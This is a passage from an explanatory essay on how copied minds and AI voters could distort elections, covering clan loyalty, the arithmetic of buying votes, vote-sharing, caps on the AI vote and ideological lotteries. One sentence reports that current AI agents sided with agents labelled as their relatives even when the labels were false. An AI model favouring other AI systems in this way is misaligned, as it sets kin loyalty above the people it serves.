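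Hanson also assumed that ems would arrive long before AI software could match people. He told The Jim Rutt Show that researchers' estimates of past progress implied AI would need another two to four centuries of work. AI has advanced far faster, so the first copied voters would probably be AI systems rather than emulated people. Shared debts could unite copies of either kind, but AI copies would have no human past in common.

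### Is a clan a tribe?

A John who votes for another John because they are both Johns fits the definition of tribal politics. Copying could also recreate the nested loyalties of the Nuer. Hanson notes that copies made at different times would resemble one another to different degrees. Johns who separated last week might therefore side with each other against Johns who separated last year, and all the Johns might unite against the Marys.

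Copies of the same voter could vote alike without any loyalty to one another. If they all want lower taxes, each will vote for lower taxes even if he has never heard of the others. The difference would show when a rival offered one of them more than his clan's candidate did. If he stayed with the clan because it was his clan, that would be tribal politics. If he stayed because the clan's debts were also his, the clan would be closer to a family firm. Copies that someone designed to want one party's victory would hardly be a group, since politically they would amount to one person with many votes.

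Hanson thinks ems would feel so secure in their clan that they would put more energy into identifying with their job and team. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that industrial economies had to suppress family clans, because firms and cities needed people who would move, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. Copies have stronger reasons to cooperate than relatives do, so their favouritism could do more damage. He therefore expects firms and cities to guard against it and to avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

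### Would copies stay loyal?

Two copies are identical only at the moment of copying, and their interests can diverge immediately. In an example from Hanson's 1994 essay, a contract lawyer considers letting someone copy her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start from scratch, perhaps in debt for her own hardware. They would have the same memories and character, but if each cared mainly about her own comfort, the original would vote against cancelling debts and the copy would vote for it. They would also compete for the same work. Copying a selfish person therefore produces rivals unless the original and her copies share their money. An AI that cared only about which party won would have no such conflict with its copies, because they would all want the same party to win.

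Copies' opinions can also drift apart. Hanson thought that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. He expected someone with a million copies to try hard to be different from them, and cited a claim that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grew up apart. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes about a world of human clones, predicts considerable political disagreement within clans because genes have a limited influence on political and religious views. It also predicts that clans would still be powerful, partly because each would build up private knowledge about how to keep its members healthy and train them well, and anyone who left would lose the benefit of it. Copied minds would start out more alike than clones because they would also share memories. But common origin may matter less than it seems, since current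 AI agents have sided with agents labeled as their relatives even when the labels were false.

A simple formula shows how much disloyalty would protect human voters. If a share $d$ of the copies vote against their maker, each of those votes cancels one of his, so outvoting $H$ united people takes more than

$$N=\frac{H}{1-2d}$$

copies. The table applies this to 100 million people, at $10 a copy.

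| Share of copies that vote against their maker | Copies he needs (just over) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | $1 billion |
| 10% | 125 million | $1.25 billion |
| 25% | 200 million | $2 billion |
| 40% | 500 million | $5 billion |
| 50% | No number is enough | – |

If some copies vote against their maker, the election becomes more expensive to buy, but the purchase fails only if about half the copies do so. Copies would also need time to change their minds. Hanson expects ems to make many copies that last a single working day, and someone buying an election could likewise create voters that morning and delete them that night. Requiring voters to have existed for a year would raise the price and give the copies time to disagree with their maker.

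### Dividing one vote among the copies

Shulman and Bostrom treat copied voters as a fairness problem. They assume that some digital minds could matter morally at least as much as people, and they suggest that a mind shouldn't have a lower status merely because of what it is made of or how it came to exist. A limit on copied voters would then need a justification that also worked for people, so they ask what countries would do if people could copy themselves. They expect countries would change their constitutions to stop elections from depending on who could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible rule would make anyone who copied herself share her vote with her copies. If a woman made 999 copies, she and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote.

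Vote-sharing, in which a person's copies split one vote, removes the political gain from copying without treating digital minds worse than people. It gets harder to defend as the copies live their own lives. After twenty years, one of a thousand copies might have a different job, home and set of opinions from the original, but would still have only a thousandth of her neighbour's voting power. Vote-sharing also doesn't settle what to do about an AI that a company designs from scratch, since the company has no vote to share.

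Large numbers of digital minds could cause trouble even if nobody made them for their votes. Shulman and Bostrom observe that, by ordinary democratic principles, an enormous digital majority would be entitled to control the government, including welfare payments and property laws. If the government paid everyone the same basic income, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive as the digital population grew. Digital minds might still be able to live on it, so the majority would have little reason of its own to change the system. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that governments could limit reproduction with quotas, or require anyone who creates a mind to post a bond that covers its needs. They think people would accept such rules for themselves if humans could have a baby every few minutes.

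Shulman and Bostrom also consider protecting people by choosing the preferences of digital minds. Developers could create a large majority that lived well and wanted to preserve human rights and property. Many people would object to engineering a child's opinions before birth, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences anyway, and might reasonably choose ones with good results. However, such a majority would support whatever its designers intended, so someone could use the same method to protect his own company.

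### Rules for AI voters

Goldstein and Salib would consider denying the vote to AIs that only serve a particular person, because their votes would duplicate that person's. Such AIs would lose little, and human voters could agree to the rule now. But officials would have to decide which AIs had preferences of their own. A company could build an AI that took orders from nobody and sincerely wanted the company to prosper. That AI might pass any fair test of independence, even though it would be the kind of voter the company wanted.

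The law could instead cap AIs' combined share of the vote. Suppose 100 million people vote and AIs together get 25 million votes, a fifth of the total. A billion AIs would have a fortieth of a vote each, and no number of extra copies could defeat a united human electorate. But if people split 52 million to 48 million, the AIs could decide the result. A company whose copies made up just over 58% of AI voters could reverse it, even if every other AI voted the other way, so companies would still have reason to make copies. The cap would also count each AI as a fraction of a person, even if its interests matter as much as a person's. Human voters could impose the cap today, but once AIs did most of the work, it might last only if the AIs accepted it too.

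Limits on copying would control the number of voters directly, but at a much greater economic cost, because copies that could vote could also work. They would also be hard to enforce, since Hanson thinks they would need strong global coordination and surveillance, and that a ban in one country would only delay copying while others went ahead. Rival governments would have to agree, along with the companies that profited from the copies. A country acting alone could limit how many AIs registered to vote and let the rest work, but it would then need a fair way to choose the voters.

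Goldstein and Salib's remaining proposal is to require random ideological variation among new AIs. If half of a maker's copies opposed him, he would gain nothing by making more. But someone would have to choose the range of views. If lawmakers drew views equally from ten parties' programmes, a party with 1% of human support would get a tenth of the AI voters. Drawing views in proportion to human opinion would be fairer to the parties, but the AIs would mostly repeat what people had already said. Every major party would have to trust whoever ran the lottery, and AI companies would have to let inspectors check that they hadn't tampered with the results. Goldstein and Salib also mention giving all new AIs basic liberal values, which would leave them free to disagree about most things, but the parties would have to agree on which values were basic.

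Many of these rules would probably have to go into a constitution, as Goldstein and Salib say, because a party that won with copied votes could otherwise repeal them. They argue that all sides should want such protection if gaming the vote is expensive, the winner is uncertain and the contest could ruin democracy for everyone. Suppose two equally matched parties each value victory at $3 billion. Without copying, each can expect to gain $1.5 billion on average. If both spend $1 billion on copies and remain equally matched, that falls to $0.5 billion, so both should prefer a ban. But a party with enough computing power to win nine times out of ten could expect $1.7 billion after spending the same amount, so it would refuse. The best time to agree is therefore before anyone knows who will have the most computing power.

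That may also be before anyone knows whether AIs have interests that deserve a vote. If a constitution wrongly excluded them, they couldn't use elections to correct the mistake. The constitution could set a date for reconsidering the exclusion, but only humans would vote on whether to end it.
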